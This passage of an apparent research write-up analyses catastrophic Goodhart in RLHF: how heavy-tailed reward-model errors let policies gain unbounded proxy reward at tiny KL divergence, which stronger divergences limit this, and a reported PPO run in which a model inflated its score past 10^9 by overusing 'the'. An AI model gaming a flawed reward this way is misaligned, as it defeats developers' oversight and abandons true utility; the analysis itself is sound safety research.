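When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the reward has a finite mean but an infinite variance, which makes the average reward harder to estimate. At a = 1.5, the average reward of n sampled outputs typically misses the true mean by an amount of order n^(−1/3), instead of the usual n^(−1/2). But the proof of the theorem doesn't use the variance, so the KL result doesn't change when a crosses 2.

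Having more finite moments does not help either. An error with index 10 has finite moments up to the ninth, including its mean and variance, but E_0[exp(λU)] is still infinite for every positive λ, as it is for any Pareto tail. With λ = 0.01, the lower bound exp(λt) t^(−10) rises from 2 × 10^(−26) at t = 1,000 to about 2,700 at t = 10,000.

A KL budget does limit how much a policy can raise the average of log U, and the limit is inversely proportional to the tail index. If U is Pareto with index a, then log U has a light-tailed exponential distribution with mean 1/a. With a KL budget of 0.01 nats, no policy can raise the average of log U by more than 0.148/a, which is 0.074 for index 2 and 0.015 for index 10. The limit holds even for indices of 1 or less.

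A developer could therefore train on log U. Kwa and colleagues point out that one can sometimes transform a heavy-tailed reward into a light-tailed one to avoid catastrophic Goodhart. But the new objective ranks policies differently. Maximising the average logarithm gives a rise from 1 to 10 the same weight as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000, which is wrong if the large values are real.

### How rare the extreme outputs are

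Suppose we use the threshold construction to build a policy that gains 10 in proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. Solving the exact formulas for the lowest threshold that works gives these values.

| Tail index a | Threshold t | Base probability q | New probability p | Ratio p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,280 | 2.2 × 10^(−5) | 2.6 × 10^(−3) | 120 |
| 2 | 4,510 | 4.9 × 10^(−8) | 1.1 × 10^(−3) | 23,000 |
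| 3 | 13,300 | 4.3 × 10^(−13) | 5.0 × 10^(−4) | 1.2 billion |
| 10 | 93,800 | 1.9 × 10^(−50) | 9.6 × 10^(−5) | 5 × 10^45 |

From the top row to the bottom, the threshold rises by a factor of about 73, while the base probability falls by a factor of about 10^45. For a gain M and a budget ε, the threshold satisfies

t ≈ ((a − 1)/a) (M/ε) (log(p/q) − 1).

The log ratio equals a log t + log p, so both it and the threshold grow roughly in proportion to a. The base probability t^(−a) falls exponentially in a, but KL divergence depends on that probability only through its logarithm. A reward about 73 times larger can therefore offset the KL penalty for making an event 10^45 times rarer.

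The new policy produces the extreme outputs once in every 380 outputs for index 1.5 and once in about 10,400 for index 10. The base policy produces them once in 46,000 outputs for index 1.5, but only once in about 5 × 10^49 for index 10, which in practice means never. This matters for training that learns from samples.

Part of the contrast comes from the units. A Pareto error with a minimum of 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.12 when its index is 10, against 0.87 when its index is 3, so a gain of 10 is more extreme relative to the spread of the index-10 error. If we multiply the index-10 rewards by about 7 to equalise the standard deviations, the base probability rises to 5 × 10^(−41), which is still extremely small.

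However, a language model can represent outputs with a tiny base probability. Any particular long text is extremely improbable, and the sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by searching for high scores had a probability of about 10^(−582) under Llama 2-chat. At index 10, the theorem requires that outputs this improbable have rewards that continue the power law, up to 93,800 and beyond. Data from ordinary samples could not confirm this.

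### Divergences for which the index matters

A divergence that punishes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does can limit the reward, provided that the tail index is high enough. Write w(y) = π(y)/π0(y) for the ratio of new to base probability. Its average under the base policy is 1. For r above 1, the Rényi divergence of order r is

D_r(π||π0) = log E_0[w^r] / (r − 1).

The Rényi divergence D_r approaches the KL divergence as r falls to 1, provided D_r is finite for some r above 1. At r = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the variance of the density ratio w under the base policy. D_r never decreases as r rises, so for r above 1 a limit on D_r is at least as strict as the same limit on the KL divergence.

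Since w averages 1, the gain in proxy reward is E_0[(w − 1)(U − E_0[U])]. Hölder's inequality bounds it by a product of two factors:

gain ≤ (E_0[|w − 1|^r])^(1/r) × (E_0[|U − E_0[U]|^s])^(1/s), where s = r/(r − 1).

The left factor depends only on how far the policy has moved, and it goes to zero as the Rényi budget goes to zero. The right factor depends only on the reward under the base policy. For a pure Pareto reward, the right factor is finite exactly when a exceeds r/(r − 1). In that case, a Rényi budget limits the gain, and a small budget allows only a small gain.

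| Order r of the Rényi budget | Tail index must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | no finite index is enough |
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 2 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.11 |
| infinite | 1 |

If the error has tail index a, the penalty must use a divergence of order above a/(a − 1). The order must be above 1.5 for an index of 3 and above 3 for an index of 1.5, so the chi-squared divergence, which has order 2, is not strict enough when the index is 1.5.

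When r = 2, the bound is √χ² times the standard deviation of U. A policy with w = 1 + k(U − E_0[U]) attains it for a suitable constant k, as long as w is never negative. The next table gives the largest gain for χ² = 0.01, which implies a KL divergence of at most 0.00995 nats.

| Tail index a | Cap B = 10^4 | Cap B = 10^6 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.97 | 6.3 | unlimited |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.50 | unlimited |
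| 3 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

With index 3, no policy in this set can gain a tenth of a unit, whereas a KL budget of nearly the same size allows an arbitrarily large gain. The four policies that gained 10 with 0.01 nats of KL divergence have Rényi divergences of order 2 equal to 0.27, 3.3, 13 and 96 nats for indices 1.5, 2, 3 and 10, respectively.

The penalty on ordinary improvements does not increase nearly as much. Shifting a Gaussian V upwards by v standard deviations produces a KL divergence of v²/2 nats and an order-r Rényi divergence of rv²/2 nats, so at order 2 the divergence is only twice the KL value.

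### Why the bound fails at r/(r − 1) and below

The threshold construction shows that no bound exists when a is below r/(r − 1). Hölder's inequality gives no bound when a is at most r/(r − 1), because its right factor is infinite, but this alone would not rule out a bound proved by another method.

For small p and much smaller q, the construction has E_0[w^r] ≈ 1 + p^r/q^(r−1), because w equals p/q on a set of base probability q. Suppose the budget allows the last term to be some fixed κ. Solving for p with q = t^(−a) gives p = κ^(1/r) t^(−a/s), and therefore

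gain ≈ κ^(1/r) (a/(a − 1)) t^(1 − a/s).

If a is below s, the exponent of t is positive and the gain grows without limit as the threshold t rises. For example, with r = 2, a = 1.5 and κ = 0.01, the gain is about 0.3 t^(1/4), which reaches 10 at a threshold of about 1.2 million. If a is above s, the exponent is negative, so raising the threshold reduces the gain.

At a = s the exponent is zero, and a single threshold gives the same modest gain wherever the policy places it. To gain more, the policy has to combine thresholds. Each tenfold range of rewards contributes equally to E_0[U^s]; for example, rewards between 10 and 100 contribute as much as those between 100 and 1,000. A policy that spreads its budget over n such ranges gains an amount proportional to n^(1/s), which grows without limit but very slowly. For index 2 and χ² = 0.01, a gain of 10 would require rewards as high as about 10^2172,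 so the failure at this boundary has no practical importance.

Slowly varying factors can also make the gain limited in the boundary case. A tail proportional to 1/(t² (log t)²) has index 2 but a finite variance, so a chi-squared budget limits the gain. The tail e/(t (log t)²), however, has a finite mean but an infinite average of U^s for every s above 1, so a Rényi budget of any finite order leaves the reward unlimited.

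Research on model risk reaches the same condition by studying tails instead of averages. Blanchet and Murthy take a reference model with tail index a and find the largest probability that any model within a given Rényi divergence of order r assigns to values above x. As x grows, this worst-case probability falls with index a(r − 1)/r, which is above 1 exactly when a exceeds r/(r − 1). The index does not depend on the size of the divergence budget. Kruse and colleagues obtain the same limit for polynomial divergences, which are increasing functions of Rényi divergences, but they state it in terms of density exponents, which are one larger than tail indices. Deo assumes only a regularly varying tail and proves that, if a lies strictly between 1 and r/(r − 1), some model within any such budget has an infinite mean.

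A Rényi budget can limit the average reward while still letting the most extreme outputs become much more common. With r = 2 and a = 3, the average is bounded, but a policy within the budget can have a reward tail with an index barely above 1.5. In Deo's analysis of expected shortfall, moving from the reference model to the worst case multiplies the growth exponent by r/(r − 1), which is 2 here. For the most extreme one in a million outcomes, the average reward is therefore of order 100 under the reference model and of order 10,000 in the worst case.

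Every Rényi order r above 1 works for some power laws, while KL, the limit as r falls to 1, works for none. Kruse and colleagues explain that Rényi divergences converge to KL only for models at which they are finite for some r above 1, and that KL fails because of models with finite KL but infinite Rényi divergence. The single policy with infinite expected reward multiplies each output's base probability by U^(a−1)/a. For a = 2, its KL divergence is 0.307 nats. Its Rényi divergence is 0.36 at order 1.1, 0.69 at order 1.5 and 1.87 at order 1.9, and it is infinite from order 2 upwards, so an order of 2 excludes this policy but lower orders admit it.

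### Guarantees for lighter tails

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL budget in RLHF by a Rényi budget, and they prove that this prevents unlimited proxy reward. Their guarantee assumes that the reward is sub-Weibull, meaning that for some positive K and θ

P(|U − E_0[U]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ).

With θ below 1, this includes rewards with tails too heavy for a KL penalty to limit. But every such tail eventually falls faster than any power law, so all moments are finite and a Rényi budget of any order above 1 is enough to limit the reward. The guarantee does not extend to Pareto errors. For an index of 1.5, a Rényi budget of order 2 still permits unlimited reward.

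Their description of the best policy does carry over, because it requires only that the average of |U|^(r/(r−1)) be finite. When the budget is too small for the policy to give only outputs with the maximum reward, the optimum is

w(y) proportional to (U(y) − τ)^(1/(r−1)) where U(y) exceeds τ, and zero elsewhere,

with the cutoff τ chosen to use up the budget. If τ lies below every possible reward, nothing is cut off, and at r = 2 this is the linear policy described earlier. Zhang and colleagues credit the cutoff with limiting the influence of extreme rewards. That cannot be right, since the cutoff removes outputs with low rewards. The protection comes from the power: w grows only like U^(1/(r−1)), whereas exponential tilting makes it grow like exp(U/β).

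The main bound in their paper is also looser than it needs to be at small budgets. If the centred reward has size C in the norm they use, a policy's gain is at most

C (2^(1/θ) (D_r + C_(r,θ))^(1/θ) + 2),

where C_(r,θ) is a positive constant. At D_r = 0 the policy equals the base policy and gains nothing, yet the bound stays positive. For θ = 1/2 and r = 2 it is at least 8.9 C, and for r = 1.1 it is at least 690 C. So the theorem rules out infinite reward at a fixed budget, but it does not show that a small budget keeps the gain small. Hölder's inequality shows this for the same rewards, and for Pareto rewards of sufficiently high index.

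Zhang and colleagues also study best-of-n sampling, in which the developer draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This method never makes any output more than n times as likely as under the base policy, so all its Rényi divergences are at most log n. Zhang and colleagues show that, for sub-Weibull rewards, the average reward grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). For a Pareto reward with a above 1, the average is still finite but grows much faster, like n^(1/a). With n = 100, the average reward of the selected output is 58 for a tail index of 1.5, 18 for 2, 6.3 for 3 and 1.7 for 10. The KL divergence is about 3.6 nats in all four cases.

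A budget of infinite order caps w at some constant C, and best-of-n is a special case. Kruse and colleagues describe the worst model under such a cap, which assigns zero density below a threshold and C times the reference density above it. The highest possible average for a Pareto reward with index a is therefore (a/(a − 1)) C^(1/a). If a policy may at most double the probability of any output (C = 2), the average can rise from 2 to 2.83 for index 2, and from 11 to 20.7 for index 1.1.

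### Choosing the order

To choose a Rényi order, a developer needs a lower bound on the tail index of the reward. If the developer estimates from data that the index is between 1.5 and 3, the order must exceed 3, the threshold for an index of 1.5. Blanchet and Murthy suggest a related procedure for risk models, where the analyst picks the order so that the worst-case index matches a confidence interval for the estimated index.

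*The Joint Impact of F-Divergences and Reference Models*, the published version of the work by Kruse and co-authors, concludes that no single divergence in the family that includes KL and chi-squared is appropriate for all reference models. But "appropriate" there means suited to risk analysis, where the ball should include plausible models with heavier tails and exclude absurd ones. A developer who only wants to limit the average reward has no reason to include heavier tails. To exclude them, Deo constructs balls with divergences that grow faster than any power of w. Such a divergence bounds E_0[w^r] for every finite r, so by Hölder's inequality it limits the average reward for every Pareto index above 1.

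Even a limited gain in proxy reward can consist mostly of error. Suppose χ² = 0.01, true utility V is uniformly distributed with variance 1, and the error X is independent of V. Under the linear policy that maximises the proxy reward, the gain is divided between V and X in proportion to their variances. With a Pareto error of index 3, V rises by 0.076, compared with 0.1 under a perfect reward, and the error adds 0.057 to the proxy reward. With an index of 2.1, the error has a variance of 17.4, and V rises by only 0.023 while the proxy reward rises by 0.43. The chi-squared constraint prevents catastrophic Goodhart in both cases, but the part of the gain that is true utility approaches zero as the index falls towards 2.

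## Does the result hold for a language model that writes one token at a time?

The result holds for any single prompt. The threshold construction changes the probabilities of whole outputs, but a language model only sets the probability of the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that some choice of next-token probabilities reproduces the reweighted outputs exactly, with a token-level KL penalty no larger than the KL divergence between the distributions of whole outputs. The theorem requires the policy to control everything that happens after the prompt, so it does not cover an agent in an uncertain environment.

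### The setting

Kwa and colleagues treat writing as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly takes an action that leads from one state to another. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, and the action is the next token. They assume two things:

- Each action has a certain result. The chosen token joins the end of the text, and nothing else happens.
- The reward depends only on the final state, which is the finished text. A text is finished when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a maximum length.

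The reward of a finished text may still be random, for instance if human raters disagree. The proof uses each text's average reward, so scoring noise does not help make the reward heavy-tailed.

The second assumption matters more in settings such as board games, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. If the reward depended on the sequence, a policy whose input was only the position could not favour one sequence over another. A language model does not have this limitation, because its input includes every earlier token.

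Since a finite vocabulary and length make every reward bounded, the theorem describes a wide range of scores, not a literal limit.

### From whole texts to next tokens

The first step multiplies the base probability of each finished text y by a weight w(y) that depends only on the text's reward. In the threshold construction, w(y) is p/q if the reward is above t and (1 − p)/(1 − q) otherwise.

The second step finds the next-token probabilities. Let z be an unfinished text, and let W(z) be the average weight of the finished texts that the base policy would write from z. Adding up the new probabilities of all finished texts that begin with z gives π0(z) W(z). The new probability that token v follows z is therefore

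π(v | z) = π0(v | z) × W(zv) / W(z).

A token becomes more likely if it raises the average weight of the possible endings. When these probabilities are multiplied along a whole text, every W cancels except the first, which is 1, and the last, which is w(y). Each text therefore has the same probability as in the first step, π0(y) w(y).

The same formula works for exponential tilting, with exp(U/β) as the weight, whenever the weight's average is finite. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to guide a 70-billion-parameter language model. A second, 1-billion-parameter model predicts the rewards of the base policy's continuations, and these predictions determine how much to raise or lower each token's probability.

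In the threshold construction, W(z) depends only on q(z), the base probability that a text beginning with z ends above the threshold. When p is small, W(z) is roughly 1 + q(z) p/q. The new policy therefore writes almost exactly like the base policy until q(z) gets close to q/p. With the earlier values of q = 10^(−8) and p = 1/1,000, q/p is 1 in 100,000. When the base policy has that chance of ending above the threshold from z, the new policy has about a one in two chance.

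The third step compares the divergences. The log ratio of a text's two probabilities is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Averaging over texts from the new policy gives

KL(π||π0) = E_π[ sum over positions i of KL( π(· | y_1…y_(i−1)) || π0(· | y_1…y_(i−1)) ) ].

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of this. The log ratio at position i depends only on the first i tokens, so averaging it over the token at position i, with the earlier tokens fixed, gives the token-level KL divergence there. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) points out that this also holds for texts of different lengths if the vocabulary includes the end-of-text token.

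### A tree with three tokens

Suppose every text has three tokens, each either A or B, and the base policy picks B 1% of the time at each position. The text BBB has a base probability of one in a million. If BBB has a reward of one million and every other text has a reward of zero, the base policy's average reward is 1. The new policy raises the probability of BBB to one in a thousand, which raises the average reward to 1,000.

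| Text so far | Probability of B next, base | Probability of B next, new | Token-level KL in nats | How often the new policy gets here | Contribution to total KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.1% | 0.00005 | always | 0.00005 |
| B | 1% | 10% | 0.144 | 1 in 91 texts | 0.00159 |
| BB | 1% | 91% | 3.89 | 1 in 910 texts | 0.00427 |
| Any text with an A | 1% | 1% | 0 | 99% of texts by the second token | 0 |

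The contributions add up to 0.0059 nats, which matches the formula for whole texts at these values of p and q. Almost three quarters of the total comes from the last token, where the new policy differs enormously from the base policy but rarely reaches that point. The first token, which every text has, contributes less than 1%.

Once a text contains an A, it can no longer become BBB, so the remaining tokens keep their base probabilities. In the 99% of texts that begin with A, only the first token's probability changes, with a log ratio of −0.001.

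Along BBB, the three log ratios are 0.09, 2.30 and 4.51, which add up to log(p/q), or 6.91. Each is the change in log W(z) when its token is added. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the corresponding rule for the optimum under a KL penalty: each token's log ratio reflects the change in the value of the text so far.

The tree affects which tokens contribute to the divergence but not the total. If the base policy chose B at the first position only once in a million texts and then always continued with BB, all 0.0059 nats would come from the first token.

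A developer must measure the token-level divergences on unfinished texts written by the new policy. Measuring them on the base policy's texts instead would give a total of only 0.0019 nats in the example, about a third of the true value, because the base policy reaches BB only once in 10,000 texts.

### Adding or averaging over tokens

Kwa and colleagues define the KL penalty as an average over the states in a text, not a sum. The average cannot exceed the sum, because every text has at least one token and no token-level divergence is negative. In the example, the average is 0.0020 nats. The theorem therefore holds for either penalty.

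*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes summing the token-level KL terms as a popular method, whereas *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for catalyst research, averages them over the length of the text. For a text of 1,000 tokens, averaging makes the penalty a thousand times weaker at the same β.

The average divergence per token is also a weaker guide to true utility, because the limit on how far V can move depends on the total divergence between whole texts. A policy that averages 0.001 nats per token over texts of 2,000 tokens has a total divergence of 2 nats, enough to move a sub-Gaussian V by up to two standard deviations. But for the policies constructed in Theorem 3, the total divergence goes to zero, so V stays near its base value.

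Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose penalising changes in which states a policy visits, not changes in its actions. Kwa and colleagues note that KL has the same weakness when used this way. For a language model, the states are unfinished texts. Their distribution at any position has a KL divergence no larger than that of the finished texts, so it also goes to zero.

### Can a real model compute these probabilities?

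Theorem 3 shows that suitable next-token probabilities exist, but not that a neural network of reasonable size can compute them. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) stresses that one can always split the probability of a text into next-token probabilities, but these may be hard to compute even when whole texts are easy to generate. The paper cites an example by Wu in which each text is a number followed by its prime factors. A program can choose the factors first and multiply them, but a model that writes from left to right must factor the number it has just written.

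If a faulty reward model gave enormous scores to exactly such texts, the threshold policy would have to factor large numbers, which no known classical algorithm can do efficiently. A model could memorise one high-scoring text instead, but this increases the divergence. For example, if a text of 1,000 tokens has a base probability of exp(−1,000), producing it once in 1,000 outputs gives a KL divergence of 0.99 nats. The threshold policy in the earlier example, which spread the same probability of one in 1,000 over all texts above the threshold, needed only 0.0105 nats.

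### When the environment is random

The proof fails if the reward depends partly on chance events that the policy doesn't control. Suppose an agent can either do nothing, for a reward of zero, or buy a share, whose payoff has a Pareto distribution with index 2 and mean 2. The base policy buys half the time, so its reward is heavy-tailed with mean 1. The threshold construction would require large payoffs to become more frequent among purchases, but the agent can only change how often it buys. No policy can average more than 2, however large its KL divergence, and a policy within 0.01 nats of the base policy can average at most 1.14.

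Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that if actions have deterministic results, some policy exactly reproduces the exponentially reweighted distribution over sequences of states and actions. Otherwise, reweighting also changes the probabilities of random events in the environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as assuming that the agent can influence those probabilities.

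A policy that copies the actions from the reweighted sequences can do badly. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions, which the original policy chooses equally often. The first always gives a reward of 1, and the second sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. Of the cases with a reward of 1, two thirds used the first action and one third used the second, so a policy trained to imitate them averages −0.17.

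The effect can be much larger with exponential weights. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes a problem called the jackpot MDP, in which a safe action gives a reward of 1/4 at every later step. A gamble gives a reward of 1 at every later step if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the gamble succeeds once in 8.9 million attempts, a reward of 1 at every later step totals 40 after discounting, and β is 1.25. If the base policy chooses both actions equally often, more than 99% of the reweighted sequences contain the gamble. The optimal policy under a KL penalty takes the safe action more than 99.9% of the time, because it cannot change the gamble's odds.

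Paster and colleagues prove that conditioning on an outcome works if, given the history and the agent's actions, knowing the outcome doesn't change the probabilities of the next state. Appending a chosen token always meets this condition because the history and the token determine the next state. The condition can fail when a user's replies or web search results enter the text. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with random transitions.

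Randomness does not always prevent the problem. If the agent in the share example could also choose how much to invest, and the base policy's investments had a Pareto tail, the average payoff for a given investment would be heavy-tailed too. The agent could then apply the threshold construction to the size of its investments. The limit on changes in a light-tailed V still holds in a random environment, because it applies to every distribution of outcomes, including those a policy can produce.

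### Many prompts

The proof of Theorem 3 covers one fixed prompt, because it multiplies only token probabilities and has no factor for the starting state. Training uses many prompts, and because the model does not control them, they are another source of randomness. In the standard objective, as given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both the reward and the KL penalty are averages over prompts.

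A heavy tail in rewards pooled from all prompts is not enough for the theorem. Suppose the mean reward varies across prompts with a Pareto tail, but the rewards for any given prompt are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled rewards are heavy-tailed, but a policy with an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the average reward by at most 0.14.

However, if even one prompt has a heavy-tailed reward, the theorem applies to that prompt, and the average reward over all prompts is unlimited too.

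The average KL divergence can also be small when the policy has changed greatly on one prompt. With 1,000 equally common prompts, a policy can move 10 nats from the base policy on one of them, stay the same on the rest, and have an average divergence of only 0.01 nats. If the reward for that prompt is Pareto with index 2, the policy can answer it only with outputs that score above 148, which the base policy produces once in 22,000 attempts. True utility on that prompt could then change by as much as 4.5 standard deviations, but the average over all prompts would change by at most 0.0045.

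Concentrating the divergence in this way can produce a large gain even if the reward is light-tailed for every prompt. Suppose the reward is exponential, with mean 10,000 for one prompt in 10,000 and mean 1 for the rest. A policy with a divergence of 100 nats on the rare prompt and zero on the others has an average divergence of 0.01 nats and gains about 105 in average reward. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the divergence on each prompt separately. With a limit of 0.01 nats per prompt, the largest possible gain in average reward in this example is about 0.3. Such a limit does not help on a prompt whose reward is heavy-tailed.

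## Would training find such policies?

Ordinary training is unlikely to find these low-KL policies because it learns from sampled outputs, and the outputs these policies rely on are usually too rare to be sampled. Researchers have trained models on heavy-tailed rewards and seen the proxy reward rise sharply while quality collapsed, but no experiment has shown this at a vanishing KL divergence.

### The optimiser has to meet an extreme output first

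*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes policy-gradient training as a language model learning from its own generations, reweighted by their rewards. The algorithm makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, but it cannot directly reinforce an output it has never sampled.

An event with base probability q first appears after 1/q samples on average. For a Pareto error of index 2, the threshold policy that gained 10 in proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats relied on outputs with a total base probability of 4.9 × 10^(−8), so the first one would take about 20 million samples to appear. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports 107,520 recorded responses over 35 training steps. That many samples from the base policy would have only a 0.5% chance of containing such an output.

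Rare outputs still count in the objective. For a reward that is never negative, the expected reward is the integral of P(U > τ) over all thresholds τ. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising it weights the gradients of these probabilities equally, however rarely the policy reaches each threshold. But under the base policy, the outputs in the example contribute only 0.0004 to an average reward of 2, so even an exact gradient would at first raise their probability only slowly. The paper proposes an objective that gives more weight to thresholds the policy seldom reaches. This helps a model learn from rare successes, but if the highest rewards are errors, it would also reinforce those errors more strongly.

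However, training doesn't have to draw the most extreme outputs from the base policy, because the policy changes as it learns. Suppose each round of training draws 10,000 outputs, keeps the 100 with the highest rewards, and teaches the model to produce only outputs with rewards at least that high. Among those outputs, the model keeps the base policy's relative probabilities. With a Pareto reward of index 2, each round raises the threshold tenfold. After five rounds and 50,000 samples, the model produces only outputs with rewards above 100,000, which the base policy produces once in 10 billion attempts.

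This calculation is idealised because it assumes that the model can infer a whole class of outputs from 100 examples, but it shows how training could reach outputs that direct sampling never would. However, the resulting policy is 23 nats from the base policy. To lower its KL, the policy would have to return to ordinary outputs almost all the time while keeping a small chance of extreme ones. A fixed KL penalty does not push training towards this when full selection scores better.

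### A procedure that needs no threshold

Sampling and ranking are still enough to produce a low-KL policy with a high proxy reward. With probability δ, the new policy draws N outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Otherwise, it returns a single draw. This method requires no knowledge of the tail or of any output's probability, and it resembles the selector that Zhang and colleagues analysed for Weibull draws.

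To find the KL divergence of the best of N draws, let u be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score below it. If ties are impossible, u has density N u^(N−1), compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. The average log ratio is therefore log N + (N − 1) E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/N,

KL(best of N||π0) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

When ties are possible, this is an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) also treats the usual formula as an upper bound. Because KL divergence is convex, mixing gives

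KL(π||π0) ≤ δ (log N − (N − 1)/N).

The bound does not depend on the tail of the reward, but the gain does. Carpentier and Valko (2026), in *Extreme bandits*, prove that for a tail close to C t^(−a) with a above 1, the expected maximum of N draws is approximately

(NC)^(1/a) Γ(1 − 1/a),

where Γ is the gamma function. For a pure Pareto reward of index 2, C is 1 and Γ(1/2) is about 1.77, so the best of a million draws has an average reward of about 1,772.

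With N = 10^6 and δ = 0.005, the gain is 0.005 × (1,772 − 2), or about 8.9. The KL divergence is at most 0.005 × 12.8 = 0.064 nats, and a direct calculation gives about 0.033. If V is sub-Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the average V of the best of a million draws can differ from the base average by at most 5.1, so the mixture can change average V by at most 0.025. If V is also independent of the error, the actual change is about 0.00001.

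The mixture can also reach both limits of the theorem. If δ = N^(−s) for some s between 0 and 1/a, the gain grows like N^(1/a − s), while the KL bound falls roughly like N^(−s) log N. The table uses a = 2 and s = 0.3.

| Draws N | Probability δ | Gain in proxy reward | Upper bound on KL in nats | Average draws per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.063 | 11 | 0.52 | 630 |
| 10^6 | 0.016 | 28 | 0.20 | 16,000 |
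| 10^8 | 0.0040 | 71 | 0.069 | 400,000 |
| 10^10 | 0.0010 | 177 | 0.022 | 10 million |

The last column shows how many outputs a developer would have to generate for each one returned. A gain of 177 at about 0.02 nats would require 10 million. The developer would also have to choose a small δ deliberately, whereas someone who wants high scores would return the best of N every time.

### Ordinary best-of-N selection

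Best-of-N, which returns the best of N outputs every time, corresponds to δ = 1. In the simulations by Kwa and colleagues, true utility usually peaked at an N of about 100 to 1,000 when the error was heavy-tailed, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 3.6 to 5.9 nats. The largest N, 65,536, corresponds to 10.1 nats. Utility therefore fell at a large KL divergence in these simulations.

Utility peaks at different points depending on how the rare, large values of V compare with those of the error. V had twice the error's standard deviation. When V is Gaussian and the error has 3 degrees of freedom, V exceeds 6.2 once in 1,000 draws, and the error exceeds 5.9 equally often. At once in 10,000 draws, the thresholds are 7.4 for V and 12.8 for the error, so the highest scores come mainly from error. When V has 10 degrees of freedom and the error has 5, the once-in-10,000 threshold is still higher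 for V, at 10.2 against 7.5, so utility peaked much later. The Lévy error has a tail index of only 1/2, so its extreme values dominate the score almost immediately.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) explains that best-of-N, unlike training, uses only the ranking of the outputs, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves its choice unchanged. For example, raising positive scores to the eighth power can give the proxy a heavy tail, but best-of-N still returns the same output, with the same true utility.

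The quality of the selected output depends on which kind of output gets the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-N on questions with checkable answers as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose half of 10,000 answers are correct, and scores have a Pareto tail of index 3 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones. The best correct score is then typically around 17 and the best wrong score around 71, so a wrong answer usually wins. Taking the logarithm of every score would make both tails light, but the same answer would still win.

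Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, recommend more cautious selection when rewards are heavy-tailed. But they scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy when many responses score close to 1, so their analysis does not apply directly to Pareto errors.

### Training on an artificial heavy-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues also tested the idea with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, and used the score of a reward model of the same size as the true utility. The proxy reward was this score plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared in the response. They limited responses to 256 tokens, did not clip rewards, and used a controller that adjusted β to target a KL divergence of 0.5.

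Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, it began using the word very often, and the proxy reward exceeded 10^9. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the basic pattern of catastrophic Goodhart can occur in RLHF with heavy-tailed errors. They caution that the outcome depends on the settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

Because of the error, each additional "the" raised the score, so the model could easily reach extreme rewards step by step, starting from slightly unusual text, without first sampling a response full of the word. It could not do this step by step if the reward model gave an enormous score only to one obscure sequence.

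The experiment does not show that the final policy had a small KL divergence. Responses filled with "the" are extremely improbable under the base policy, so a model that regularly writes them must have moved far from it. A KL target of 0.5 does not rule this out, because a controller adjusts β only gradually. If it can raise β by at most 2% at a time, as in the first RLHF work on language models, a billionfold increase takes more than 1,000 adjustments. Kwa and colleagues report the proxy reward and sample responses for this run, but no measurements of true utility or KL divergence over time.

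### How training algorithms limit extreme rewards

The theorem concerns the expected reward, but some algorithms reduce the effect of very large rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes a response more or less likely.

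Li and colleagues prove that no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1). If one reward in a group of 16 goes to infinity, its advantage approaches 3.87 and each of the other advantages approaches −0.26. A response with a reward of a billion therefore has no more influence than one that scores slightly above 15 others that have equal rewards. This removes the main attraction of the threshold policy, which is that enormous rewards make up for the rarity of the outputs.

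The drawback of the normalisation is that an extreme reward makes all the other responses in its group look equally bad. Li and colleagues measured this by shifting one reward at a time by up to 16 standard deviations in 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses. They report that ordinary normalisation preserved only 3.5% of the contrast among the unaltered responses, while a version that compresses extreme rewards before normalising preserved 52%.

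The full method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.0 percentage points when a learned reward model supplied the reward. However, the method also changes how training handles token probabilities, and its reward component alone added only 1.0 point. The result is therefore weak evidence that extreme rewards were a serious problem in that training.

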